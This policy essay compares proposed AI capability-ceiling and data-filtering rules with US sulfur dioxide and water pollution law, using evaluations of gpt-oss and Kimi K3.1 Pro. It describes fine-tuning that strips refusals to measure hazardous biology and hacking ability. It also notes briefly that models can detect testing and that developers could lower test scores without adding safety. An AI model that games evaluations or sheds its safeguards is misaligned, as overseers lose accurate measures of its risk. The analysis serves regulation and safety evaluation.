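OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, and Moonshot released another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Each developer removed hazardous material from the training data and then measured how much dangerous ability remained, so we can apply both illustrative clauses to each model. The ceiling rule first needs two details filled in, the "level L" and the "designated test", which a regulator would have to choose.

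### Specifying a ceiling

A regulator first has to define the dangerous task. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own risk levels, offers one definition. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its tests on gpt-oss, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. This means help that makes a difference compared with what the same people could have done without the model.

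Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking amateurs to make a pathogen. To set a meaningful threshold, the regulator therefore has to choose a harmless proxy, or indicator, and specify how much elicitation the test requires, including the number of attempts and the computing budget.

The threshold also needs a margin for error. Suppose experts expect danger from a model that can solve half of all tasks of some kind, and the test contains 100 of them. A model with exactly that ability will often score 45 or lower by bad luck. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping it, the regulator must set the threshold at about 41. This margin doesn't account for weak elicitation.

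### Questions, agents and novices

Question sets are the cheapest indicator, and they have improved since WMDP-Bio. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write procedures from their own laboratory work that could not be found online, then introduce an error and describe what went wrong. The model has to diagnose the problem in a short answer, and it cannot pass by choosing the longest option or remembering a web page. Twelve experts took the same test as a human baseline.

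Test questions become less useful as models approach full marks. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview looked similar on several hacking tests where both scored near the maximum, although one was much better at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A ceiling set near the top of such a test could not distinguish a worrying model from a far more worrying one.

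Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out a long piece of work when given a computer and a goal. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated attack against a company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

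The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of threshold. In the same evaluation, according to TechInformed, K3 achieved arbitrary code execution (making the target run the attacker's own code) on none of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best comparison models achieved it on about 20. Moonshot's in-house test also requires arbitrary code execution, but on other software and with a hint, and K3 scored 33.3 percent on it. If a legislature had set L at 10 percent of exploit tasks, K3 would have passed the Chrome test and failed Moonshot's.

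Controlled trials come closest to OpenAI's definition because they measure how people perform. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a language model and compare the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with computer-based questions and coding problems. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with ordinary internet access scored 5.1 percent, and those with models scored 27.7 percent.

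The largest and longest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had a very different result. It assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Their tasks together modelled reverse genetics, a way of recovering a virus from its genetic material. About four people (5.2 percent) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. Models seemed to help people start tasks and get further through them. But participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

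The need for hands-on skill may not always protect against this risk. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out whether better advice would help more novices complete the sequence.

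A regulator who made such a trial the official test would also need far more participants than the laboratory trial, which had fewer than 80 in each group. If 5 percent of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model doubles the rate. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. Trials are therefore better suited to checking whether a cheaper indicator predicts novices' success than to approving each release.

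### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, using tools it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut the text from several biology datasets roughly in half. As far as an outsider can tell, this would probably satisfy the filtering rule. OpenAI has not published how much hazardous text the filter missed, and the rule would not require it to.

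There is only weak evidence that all this reduced the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it didn't. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

That comparison mostly tests the effect of halving, and the two models may differ in other ways. Halving removes much less than the filters of O'Brien and colleagues, since a fact that appeared in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred. So gpt-oss is weak evidence that thorough filtering fails, but it does show that a developer can comply with a filtering mandate without measurably reducing the model's hazardous ability.

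OpenAI's test of the ceiling was more demanding. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with every request, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve its skills in biology and web browsing.

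They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 overall and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A separate version trained for hacking never beat o3.

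OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability. If L is OpenAI's High threshold, gpt-oss met the ceiling rule even after fine-tuning.

Although the rule uses a threshold, the pass depends a lot on judgement, because nobody measured uplift to novices. OpenAI had previously judged o3 to be below High, and the main evidence about gpt-oss is that it resembled o3. If the earlier judgement was wrong, this one probably is too. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had started to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so it thought its best systems were already close to the threshold or over it.

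The elicitation also left out the attack that would have tested the filter most directly, which was to continue pretraining on the kind of documents that OpenAI had removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more this way. OpenAI also designed and ran the elicitation, set the threshold and convened the group that judged the result. Outside experts reviewed the method, and the model card lists recommendations that the company declined as well as those it adopted. Under the ceiling rule, a regulator would need the power to require the company to follow the recommendations it declined.

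### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes close to the best closed models on several programming tests. In its launch post, Moonshot describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" and attributes its gains to much more reinforcement learning. Maier's (2026) newsletter article on the launch, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found the model also became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this.

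Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security exercises in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both, kept the ordinary programming material, and compared the resulting model with one trained the same way but with both included.

The test uses real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has to write a working exploit in an isolated environment. The unfiltered build solved 90.5 percent of tasks within three attempts and the released model solved 81.0 percent. Antipov (2026) points out in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the test had no strict limit on time or generated text, so the result does not show that the model can break into eight out of ten programs.

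The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. The success rate fell by about a tenth, but the failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Someone who cares about how often an attack is stopped might reasonably prefer the second figure. But K3 had scored 33.3 percent, so the new training would have added 57 points without the removal, which reduced that gain by about a sixth.

The gap could also be partly luck. Moonshot has not published the test, including how many tasks it contains. For *n* tasks, and treating the two builds' results as independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

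√[(0.905 × 0.095 + 0.810 × 0.190) / *n*]

Statisticians usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they rule out chance.

| Tasks in the test | Standard error, in percentage points | Size of the 9.5-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 21 | 10.7 | 0.9 |

The table includes the last row because all three of Moonshot's scores are consistent with a 21-task test. Solving 7 of 21 tasks gives 33.3 percent, 17 gives 81.0 and 19 gives 90.5. The test size is only a guess, since multiples of 21 fit equally well and Moonshot may have averaged several runs. If the guess is right, the measured effect of the removal is two tasks. A task-by-task comparison of the two builds might still be more convincing than the table suggests, but Moonshot has not released the results needed to make one.

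If a legislature extended the filtering rule to hacking, Moonshot could argue that it had complied. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company says it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus. However, the rule requires removal before pretraining, and K3.1 Pro inherits whatever Kimi K3 learned in pretraining. A strict inspector would therefore decide that Moonshot filtered too late, while a lenient one would approve the model even though it still solves four-fifths of the exploit tasks.

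The ceiling rule gives a definite answer once someone chooses L. Both builds fail if L is 50 percent and pass if it is 95 percent. The removal changes the result only if L is between 81.0 and 90.5 percent, and a small test is too imprecise to tell whether a build's true score is above or below such a ceiling.

These scores are also for the model as Moonshot trained it. OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn its model into, but Moonshot has shown no equivalent test. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the skills Moonshot tried to weaken. A cautious regulator might therefore judge K3.1 Pro by the unfiltered build's 90.5 percent until Moonshot showed that the lower score holds after fine-tuning.

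After Moonshot AI had posted the weights for download, an outside evaluation by AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compared the model with a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole 23-step attack on the first network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither completed the hardest network. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models. It did not test exploit development, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the 81 percent. They do show that a model can go through this kind of filtering and still attack a small corporate network on its own.

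### The bare model or the deployed system

The ceiling rule applies to "a general-purpose AI model", but most people use a system in which the developer has trained the model to refuse, added filters that block some questions and answers, and kept the power to close accounts. The difference between the two is large on one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and made the model better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

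Regulation of an open-weight model should be based on the higher score. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems and decide on their own safeguards. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in AISI's tests, so there were no refusals to remove.

For closed models the answer is less obvious, because it depends on whether a capability ceiling applies to the model without safeguards or to the deployed system. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released it with safeguards. Several other developers also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of similar concerns. A ceiling at OpenAI's High threshold, applied to the model without safeguards, would have blocked the release of ChatGPT Agent and probably much of what followed it. A ceiling on the deployed system would have allowed these products as long as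 the safeguards worked.

The best argument for regulating the bare model is that safeguards are separate from it and can fail. Users find ways around them, thieves who steal the weights can run the model without them, and a company can later publish the weights of a closed model. A limit on the whole system, including its safeguards, is also harder to test. The tester has to attack the safeguards, so the result depends on the tester's effort and skill, and the test would have to be repeated throughout the product's life as the company changes its filters.

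Even so, regulating only the bare model seems too blunt for closed products. It would forbid a capable biology model even behind strong controls, such as restricting access to approved laboratories, and would give developers no reason to improve those controls. A more sensible ceiling rule would apply to the fine-tuned model if the developer publishes the weights, and to the deployed system if it doesn't, with a separate duty to protect the weights from theft. Before publishing a closed model's weights, a developer would have to pass the stricter test.

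### Fixed and relative ceilings

Level L could be a fixed score, or it could depend on the capabilities people can already get. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own High threshold, and also checked whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those models or given them the same tools, so their full abilities were probably even closer to those of gpt-oss.

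Moonshot based its justification on how K3.1 Pro compared with other models. Baptista reports that the company did not want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders, for instance by checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years.

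It makes sense to consider what is already available, because if anyone can download an equally capable model from another country, banning a domestic one protects hardly anybody and deprives its honest users. The definition of High already does this, since counterfactual uplift depends on the alternatives. But the verdict on K3.1 Pro depends on what counts as available. K3.1 Pro passes when compared with closed models, because newer ones can do more, but it fails when compared with other open-weight models, as OpenAI compared gpt-oss, because AISI found it to be the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5.

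The comparison with open models is the better one for a law about open weights. People can use a closed model only through its safeguards, which AISI and its American partner had to have switched off to measure what the American models could do. AISI treats the delay between closed and open models as advance notice of when an ability will be available without safeguards. Under Moonshot's principle, the ability counts as already available at the start of that notice period. A regulator could reasonably allow for determined users getting around some safeguards, but should not assume that all of them do so all the time.

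To measure a relative ceiling properly, researchers would need to compare people using the new model with people using the best existing one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that design by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. The participants weren't novices and the task wasn't hazardous, but researchers could use the same design to compare a proposed open-weight release with the strongest model already available for download.

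The main weakness of any relative ceiling is that it can creep upward, as Wallace and colleagues warn. If regulators let every release exceed the last by two points because two points is negligible, ten releases add 20 points without a single refusal. A ceiling tied to closed models could rise even faster. AISI found that the open models it tested on narrow cyber tasks matched closed models from four or five months earlier, whereas the lag in 2025 had been six to ten months.

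A fixed ceiling does not rise as closed models improve, although it needs occasional revision because defences improve and test questions leak. It should therefore be the binding limit, with the relative comparison as an additional check on releases below it. If Moonshot's relative comparison were the only limit, the law would eventually permit whatever closed developers had achieved some months before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed AISI's hardest network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed, in every run they finished. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

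## Sulfur dioxide and the scrubber requirement

The American government has regulated sulfur dioxide from coal plants both by limiting emissions and by requiring a method of reducing them, which allows an unusually close comparison of the two approaches. Coal contains sulfur, and burning it releases sulfur dioxide, which irritates the lungs, causes acid rain and helps form fine particles that increase deaths. In 1971 the federal government limited how much of the gas a new power plant could emit. In 1979 it required new plants to remove a set share of the gas, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. In 1990 Congress capped total national emissions and let power companies trade emission allowances.

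A scrubber cleans the exhaust after the coal has burned. The plant passes the gas through a slurry of water and lime or limestone, which removes the sulfur oxides chemically (*Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*, Environmental Law Reporter). Modern wet scrubbers can remove more than 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and cheaper dry ones 80 to 90 percent (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, 2005). London power stations had scrubbers from 1926, but only three commercial units were running at American power plants in 1971. Early American scrubbers corroded and clogged, and crews sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities had cheaper options, such as buying low-sulfur coal, washing out some of the sulfur before burning, or building tall chimneys that spread the gas over a wider area.

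### From a limit to a device

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its standard for new plants on the best system of emission reduction that had been "adequately demonstrated". EPA had scrubbers in mind, but it wrote the standard as an emissions limit of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. A plant could comply by installing a scrubber, washing its coal, or burning coal that was naturally low in sulfur.

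In 1977 Congress amended the act to require a percentage reduction from what the untreated coal would have emitted. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001) describes the two ways a plant could comply with EPA's 1979 rule. It could remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide and emit less than 1.2 pounds, or remove at least 70 percent and emit less than 0.6 pounds. Commercial coal washing removed less than 30 percent, so a new plant needed some kind of scrubber no matter which coal it burned.

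The table applies both rules to three example coals from Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). Emissions are in pounds per million Btu.

| Coal | Emissions if untreated | Removal needed under the 1971 rule | Removal needed under the 1979 rule | Emissions after meeting the 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Midwestern | 6.6 | 82% | 90% | 0.66 |
| Lower-sulfur Appalachian | 1.66 | 28% | 70% | 0.50 |
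| Low-sulfur Western | 0.8 | None | 70% | 0.24 |

The dirtiest American coal would emit about 10 pounds untreated. A plant that burned it and removed 90 percent would comply with the 1979 rule while emitting 1.0 pound, but a plant that burned the Western coal without a scrubber would violate the rule even though it would emit only 0.8 pounds.

### Clean air and dirty coal

The best-known explanation for this odd result comes from Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School, who published an article on it in 1980 and then a book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. *The Clean Air Act: Two Views*, published in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation* in 1981, summarises their account, in which a "clean air/dirty coal coalition" won first in Congress and then at the agency. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana had begun to import low-sulfur Western coal to meet the 1971 limit,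 and producers of high-sulfur Eastern coal wanted to stop them. If every new plant had to install a scrubber anyway, utilities would have much less reason to pay extra for clean coal. The United Mine Workers lobbied for scrubbing alongside the National Clean Air Coalition.

Environmentalists had their own reasons to support scrubbers. Owners of older plants wanted to meet air-quality standards by changing how they ran the plants when pollution was bad, which was hard to verify. Scrubbers were easy to understand and could go on any plant. Universal scrubbing also suited the West, where the cheapest coal was already clean and scrubbers would push emissions far below the limit. Ackerman and Hassler think the strategy backfired in the Midwest, where dirty coal was cheaper.

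Congress had to decide whether to lower the 1.2-pound limit and whether to require scrubbing. Utilities and Eastern coal interests united against doing both, which would have cost the most. Doing neither would have displeased environmentalists and Eastern coal producers. The realistic options were to lower the limit and leave scrubbing optional, or to keep the limit and require scrubbing. The coalition of environmentalists and Eastern coal producers had enough influence to get the scrubbers.

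The coalition did not ask for a straightforward vote on scrubbers. It settled for ambiguous wording in the statute, while House staff filled the committee report with calls to protect Eastern coal. Congress also added language favouring "locally available coal". When a coal company challenged that provision, Judge Hermansdorfer (1979) rejected the claim because Congress may protect some local industries at the expense of others if it has a rational basis. An industry harmed by a law that requires a particular method therefore can't count on a court to overturn it.

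Ackerman and Hassler predicted that the policy would cost the public tens of billions of dollars and leave some populous areas with dirtier air than the alternatives would. Brady (1982), in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*, explains that they blamed the form of the statute. They thought Congress should have set air-quality goals with deadlines and held the agency to them, instead of making engineering judgements it was not equipped to make.

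### The reply from inside EPA

Lowell Smith, an EPA employee who had managed one of the studies behind the rule, and Russell Randle, who had recently left the agency, reply that Ackerman and Hassler criticised the wrong rule. The article's figures describe EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required 90 percent removal for every coal. The final rule let plants with cleaner coal remove less, which made dry scrubbers possible, and it didn't name any device. EPA projected capital costs of $48 billion between 1983 and 2000, compared with $82 billion under the proposal and $40 billion under the 1971 limit. It also projected that national emissions in 1995 would be 14 percent lower than under the 1971 limit, though only 3 percent lower in the Midwest. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in April 1981.

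This answers, at least in theory, the claim that the rule would make the air dirtier, but it doesn't explain why Congress wanted a percentage reduction. Smith and Randle report in a footnote that EPA's analysis found a lower limit with optional scrubbing to be about as cost-effective as the final rule, with the difference inside the model's margin of error. The two options were nearly equal for air quality, so coal producers' interests could easily have decided the choice.

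There was also a public-health argument for scrubbers. President Carter's energy plan called for power plants to convert from oil to coal, and EPA (1977) argued in a July press release that scrubbers were the only widely available technology that could remove most of the extra sulfur dioxide. A member of Congress could have found that convincing without caring about Eastern mines. Some critics thought the agency had given in to the opposite side. One law journal article was titled *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS* (new source performance standards).

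The projected 14 percent depended on utilities building new plants, because the rule applied to existing plants only if their owners substantially modified them. Utilities built fewer new plants than expected and ran the old ones longer. NYU Law, describing a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, reports that coal plants stayed open decades longer than legislators had anticipated.

The filtering rule has the same gap, since it applies only before pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro got its new abilities from further training on an existing model. A developer who wanted to avoid an expensive filtering requirement could likewise keep improving an old, unfiltered model. The incentive to do this would probably fade faster than it did for power plants, because an old base model becomes outdated within a few years.

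### What trading saved

In 1990 Congress repealed the scrubbing requirement and set a national cap on sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. By 2000 the cap covered nearly all fossil-fuel plants and limited their total emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. A plant needed one allowance for each ton it emitted. It could sell unused allowances or save them for later, and it paid a $2,000 fine for each ton it emitted without an allowance. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power-plant emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, although the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal.

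Scrubbers accounted for only part of the reduction in sulfur dioxide. In the first phase, which covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, about half the units relied mainly on switching to low-sulfur coal or blending it in, and they accounted for 59 percent of the reductions. About a tenth of the units installed scrubbers, which accounted for 28 percent. Popp cites a higher estimate for scrubbers, 45 percent in 1995, but even by that estimate most of the reduction came from low-sulfur coal, the option that the 1979 rule had closed to new plants.

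Schmalensee and Stavins put the savings at at least 15 percent and perhaps as much as 90 percent, compared with rules that prescribed how to cut emissions. The range is wide because the underlying studies use different hypothetical rules for comparison and cover different years. Some of the savings had nothing to do with the law. Congress had deregulated railways, and the average cost of shipping coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Deregulation explains about a third of the early emission reductions. It would also have made a plain limit cheaper to meet, so not everything that plants saved by choosing their own fuel should be attributed to trading.

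Emissions trading has no sensible equivalent for AI models, because a harmless model does nothing to offset one that can help make a weapon, whereas one ton of sulfur dioxide can roughly offset another. A legislature could still copy the freedom to choose a method.

If a legislature writes level L into the ceiling rule, it should give the regulator explicit power to revise it, because a permanent figure would risk the trouble EPA had with the fixed cap on sulfur dioxide. The 1990 statute gave EPA no authority to tighten the cap when researchers found that fine particles from sulfur dioxide were far more harmful than anyone had thought. EPA tried to tighten it through a separate rule, which a court struck down in 2008. Allowances that had sold for more than $1,200 in 2005 sold for 56 cents in 2012, as state-by-state limits replaced the national market.

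### What inventors worked on

Economists had long predicted that trading would encourage more invention than prescriptive rules. Patents on sulfur dioxide control actually peaked before 1990, and Popp wanted to know whether their effects had changed. He collected data on 180 scrubbers that began operating between 1973 and 1997, and estimated the knowledge available in each year *t* from earlier patents:

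*K<sub>t</sub>* = Σ e<sup>−β₁*s*</sup> (1 − e<sup>−β₂(*s*+1)</sup>) *PAT<sub>t−s</sub>*

*PAT<sub>t−s</sub>* is the number of patents granted *s* years earlier. The first term reduces a patent's weight as it becomes obsolete, and the second raises it as the idea spreads. With Popp's main values, 0.1 for β₁ and 0.25 for β₂, a patent has its largest effect after four years. He tested whether this stock of knowledge predicted how much sulfur dioxide a new scrubber removed, controlling for the price of clean coal and the rules that applied to the plant. He used a separate term to test whether patents from the 1990s had an additional effect.

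The average patent from before 1990 raised the removal rate by 0.0003 percentage points after four years, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average patent from the 1990s raised it by 0.024 points, so with 66 patents a year, each year's patents together raised it by about 1.6 points. The older patents did save money, each cutting the annual cost of running a scrubber, which averaged $3.05 million, by about $4,100. The later ones each cut it by about $6,400.

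The scrubbers that plants installed show the same pattern.

| Rule covering the plant | Scrubbers | Remove less than 90% | Remove exactly 90% | Remove more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| 1971 limit | 80 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 1979 percentage | 41 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 1990 trading | 26 | 4% | 12% | 85% |

Under the 1979 rule, a plant gained nothing by removing 95 percent of its sulfur dioxide instead of 90, so inventors had more reason to make a 90 percent scrubber cheaper than to make one that removed more. Once plants could sell allowances, they could earn money from every extra ton they removed.

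It is less certain that trading caused the better technology. A third of the scrubbers on the oldest plants already removed more than 90 percent of sulfur dioxide, so good devices were available before 1990. After that date most companies could switch fuel, and those that still bought scrubbers tended to want very deep cuts at a few plants. The removal rates of the 26 scrubbers in the last row may therefore reflect what these buyers wanted as much as improvements in the technology. Popp did check whether the older inventions had been slow to spread. Even when he assumed that a patent had its largest effect after 17 years, they made almost no difference to removal rates.

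Taylor and colleagues judge trading less favourably. They combined patent counts with interviews, conference papers, research budgets and cost records. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year. After that year's Clean Air Act, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. The best wet scrubbers had reached 95 percent removal by 1989. The capital cost of a standard unit halved over about twenty years, and most of that fall also came before the 1990 law. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history does not show trading to be better at encouraging innovation, and they give more weight to how strict a rule is. In a separate review of nitrogen oxide controls, Hounshell and co-authors similarly found that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States came only after stringent rules.

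Both studies can be right, because Taylor and colleagues describe the best scrubbers on sale, while Popp explains differences among those that American plants installed. They also disagree less if the 1971 and 1979 rules are considered separately. Popp groups both rules as "command and control", while Taylor and colleagues regard the 1971 limit as flexible. In Popp's yearly averages, removal rates rose under the 1971 limit, levelled off under the 1979 percentage requirement, and rose again after 1990. That looks more like evidence against requiring a fixed removal percentage than against regulation without trading.

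The 1979 rule also affected methods it didn't mention. Patents for cleaning coal before it burns had grown quickly in the early 1970s, but they fell steeply after the rule, and the 1990 law did not revive them. Research moved to dry scrubbers, which could remove far more sulfur, so the rule may have done some good by ending work on a weak method. But under the 1990 law, companies found it cheapest to combine low-sulfur coal with a few wet scrubbers, and the large market that makers of dry scrubbers had expected never appeared.

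### A filtering rule on the 1979 pattern

Some businesses would gain directly if a law required filtering. Companies that sell classifiers or labelled data would have guaranteed customers, and developers that already filter would see their rivals' costs rise. Safety campaigners might accept a weak limit on capabilities in exchange for a method the public can understand, much as environmentalists accepted the old 1.2-pound limit. Support from a broad coalition would therefore be poor evidence that filtering was the best choice, although filtering could still work, as scrubbers did.

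The less obvious winners in 1977 were producers of high-sulfur coal. Suppliers of unsorted web text would gain similarly if the law required AI developers to remove a fixed percentage of hazardous material. In the invented corpus from section 2, a filter that removes 95 percent of the 100 million hazardous tokens leaves 5 million. Suppose another developer pays for carefully chosen sources that contain only 4 million. Its corpus is cleaner without any filter, but the developer would be breaking the law until it removed 3.8 million of those tokens.

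A maximum miss rate, which earlier sections considered as a way to tighten the filtering rule, has the same flaw, because capping the miss rate at 5 percent amounts to requiring a 95 percent reduction. Requiring developers to remove a fixed share of the whole corpus, such as 8 percent of all documents, would be worse, because they could comply by deleting harmless documents such as poems.

Limiting the hazardous text that remains would make more sense, as the 1971 rule limited the gas that remained. Developers could then choose cleaner sources, better filters or both. The drafter would still have to choose between limiting a rate and limiting a total. EPA expected emissions in the Mountain states to more than triple between 1975 and 1995 under the 1971 rate, because utilities would build more plants. A limit on hazardous tokens per trillion would likewise let the total grow with the corpus.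 Nobody knows yet whether the total or the rate matters more to what a model learns.

A fixed percentage would also encourage developers to make filters cheaper rather than more accurate. Cheaper scrubbers were valuable because scrubbers were expensive, but filtering is already cheap, so there is little left to save. Filters that caught more of the dangerous text and less of everything else would be more useful, but a developer that had reached the required percentage would have no legal reason to catch more.

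The filtering rule could discourage work on other methods more than the 1979 rule discouraged work on coal washing. The 1979 rule allowed utilities to wash coal, but inventors lost interest because washing alone could not satisfy the rule. The filtering rule would forbid the methods in section 2 that train on hazardous text in order to contain or unlearn it. A regulator would have to be confident that none of those methods would turn out to work better than filtering.

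### A chimney has a meter

All of this favours a limit over a method, but the sulfur dioxide limits had an advantage that the ceiling rule lacks, because a monitor in the chimney measures the gas directly. Even in 1980, EPA required the monitors to complete a sample and analysis every fifteen minutes, and continuous monitoring helped to bring compliance with the 1990 law close to 100 percent. A capability score is less reliable because it depends on the tester's skill in questioning the model, and the model can detect that it is being tested. The estimated savings from flexible sulfur rules are therefore weak evidence of what a ceiling on AI models would achieve.

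Inspecting the training data instead would be like analysing samples of a power plant's coal, an older way of checking plants. Smith and Randle preferred chimney monitors because the sulfur content of coal varies so much that a few samples can mislead. Hazardous text is probably spread even more unevenly. The sulfur in coal at least sets an upper limit on the sulfur in the smoke, but no similar scientific law connects the hazardous text in a corpus with what the model can do.

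Smith and Randle also argue that requiring a scrubber helps enforcement because it leaves utilities less reason to cheat. A utility that relies on low-sulfur coal can save money by secretly burning dirtier coal, since clean coal typically cost 20 percent more. A utility that has already built a scrubber has paid most of the cost and gains less by cheating. A developer with a working filter would likewise save almost nothing by switching it off. Under the ceiling rule, the same developer could lose an entire release over a few points on a test, so it would have a strong incentive to lower the score without making the model safer.

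## Water pollution and technology-based limits

American water law is the closest precedent for regulating a hazard whose results are hard to trace. Before 1972, federal regulators judged polluters mainly by the condition of the river they discharged into, and very rarely held any of them to account. The Clean Water Act of 1972 instead limited what could come out of each discharge pipe, based on what good treatment equipment could achieve. A legislature could set a ceiling on AI models' capabilities in a similar way.

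### Standards for rivers

The Water Quality Act of 1965 required states to set standards for waters that crossed their borders. *TMDLs* (Houck, 1997) explains the theory. A community decides what it wants a river for, such as swimming or carrying away waste. Officials determine the water quality this use requires, for example four parts per million of oxygen. They assess how each discharger affects the oxygen level and restrict the ones that push it too low. Houck calls this elegant and logical, but says it did not work very well.

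Suppose ten factories line a river and the oxygen falls to three parts per million. The river fails the standard, but each owner can blame the other nine. The government had to show which polluter was responsible, but the federal agency had almost no data on the location, size or contents of industrial discharges. The government also had to give a polluter 180 days' notice before suing, and the court then had to consider whether compliance was practical and affordable. By the end of 1970, officials had issued 14 notices of violation under the 1965 act, and no case had gone further than informal talks.

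Most governors, much of industry and senior members of the Nixon administration nevertheless wanted to keep river standards. The president's chief economic adviser, Paul McCracken, argued that uniform national rules would waste money because they ignored how people used each river. Russell Train, who chaired the president's environmental council, said he would be amazed if a nation that had sent men to the moon could not learn within five years to predict how discharges affect water quality.

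McCracken had a point, because waste that would ruin a creek may do little harm in a large, fast river. Train was too optimistic, since states were still working out which of their waters were polluted in 1997, often because environmental groups had sued. Idaho's list had grown from 32 waters to 960.

### What the 1972 act changed

The Clean Water Act made it unlawful to discharge pollutants from a pipe without a permit, and permits limit the amount of each listed pollutant. An inspector can prove a violation by sampling the wastewater, or effluent, without studying the river. Shortly before the Act, the government had tried to use a law from 1899 to write permits that would keep rivers up to standard. It had issued only 20 permits and had about 23,000 applications waiting when a court halted the programme in December 1971.

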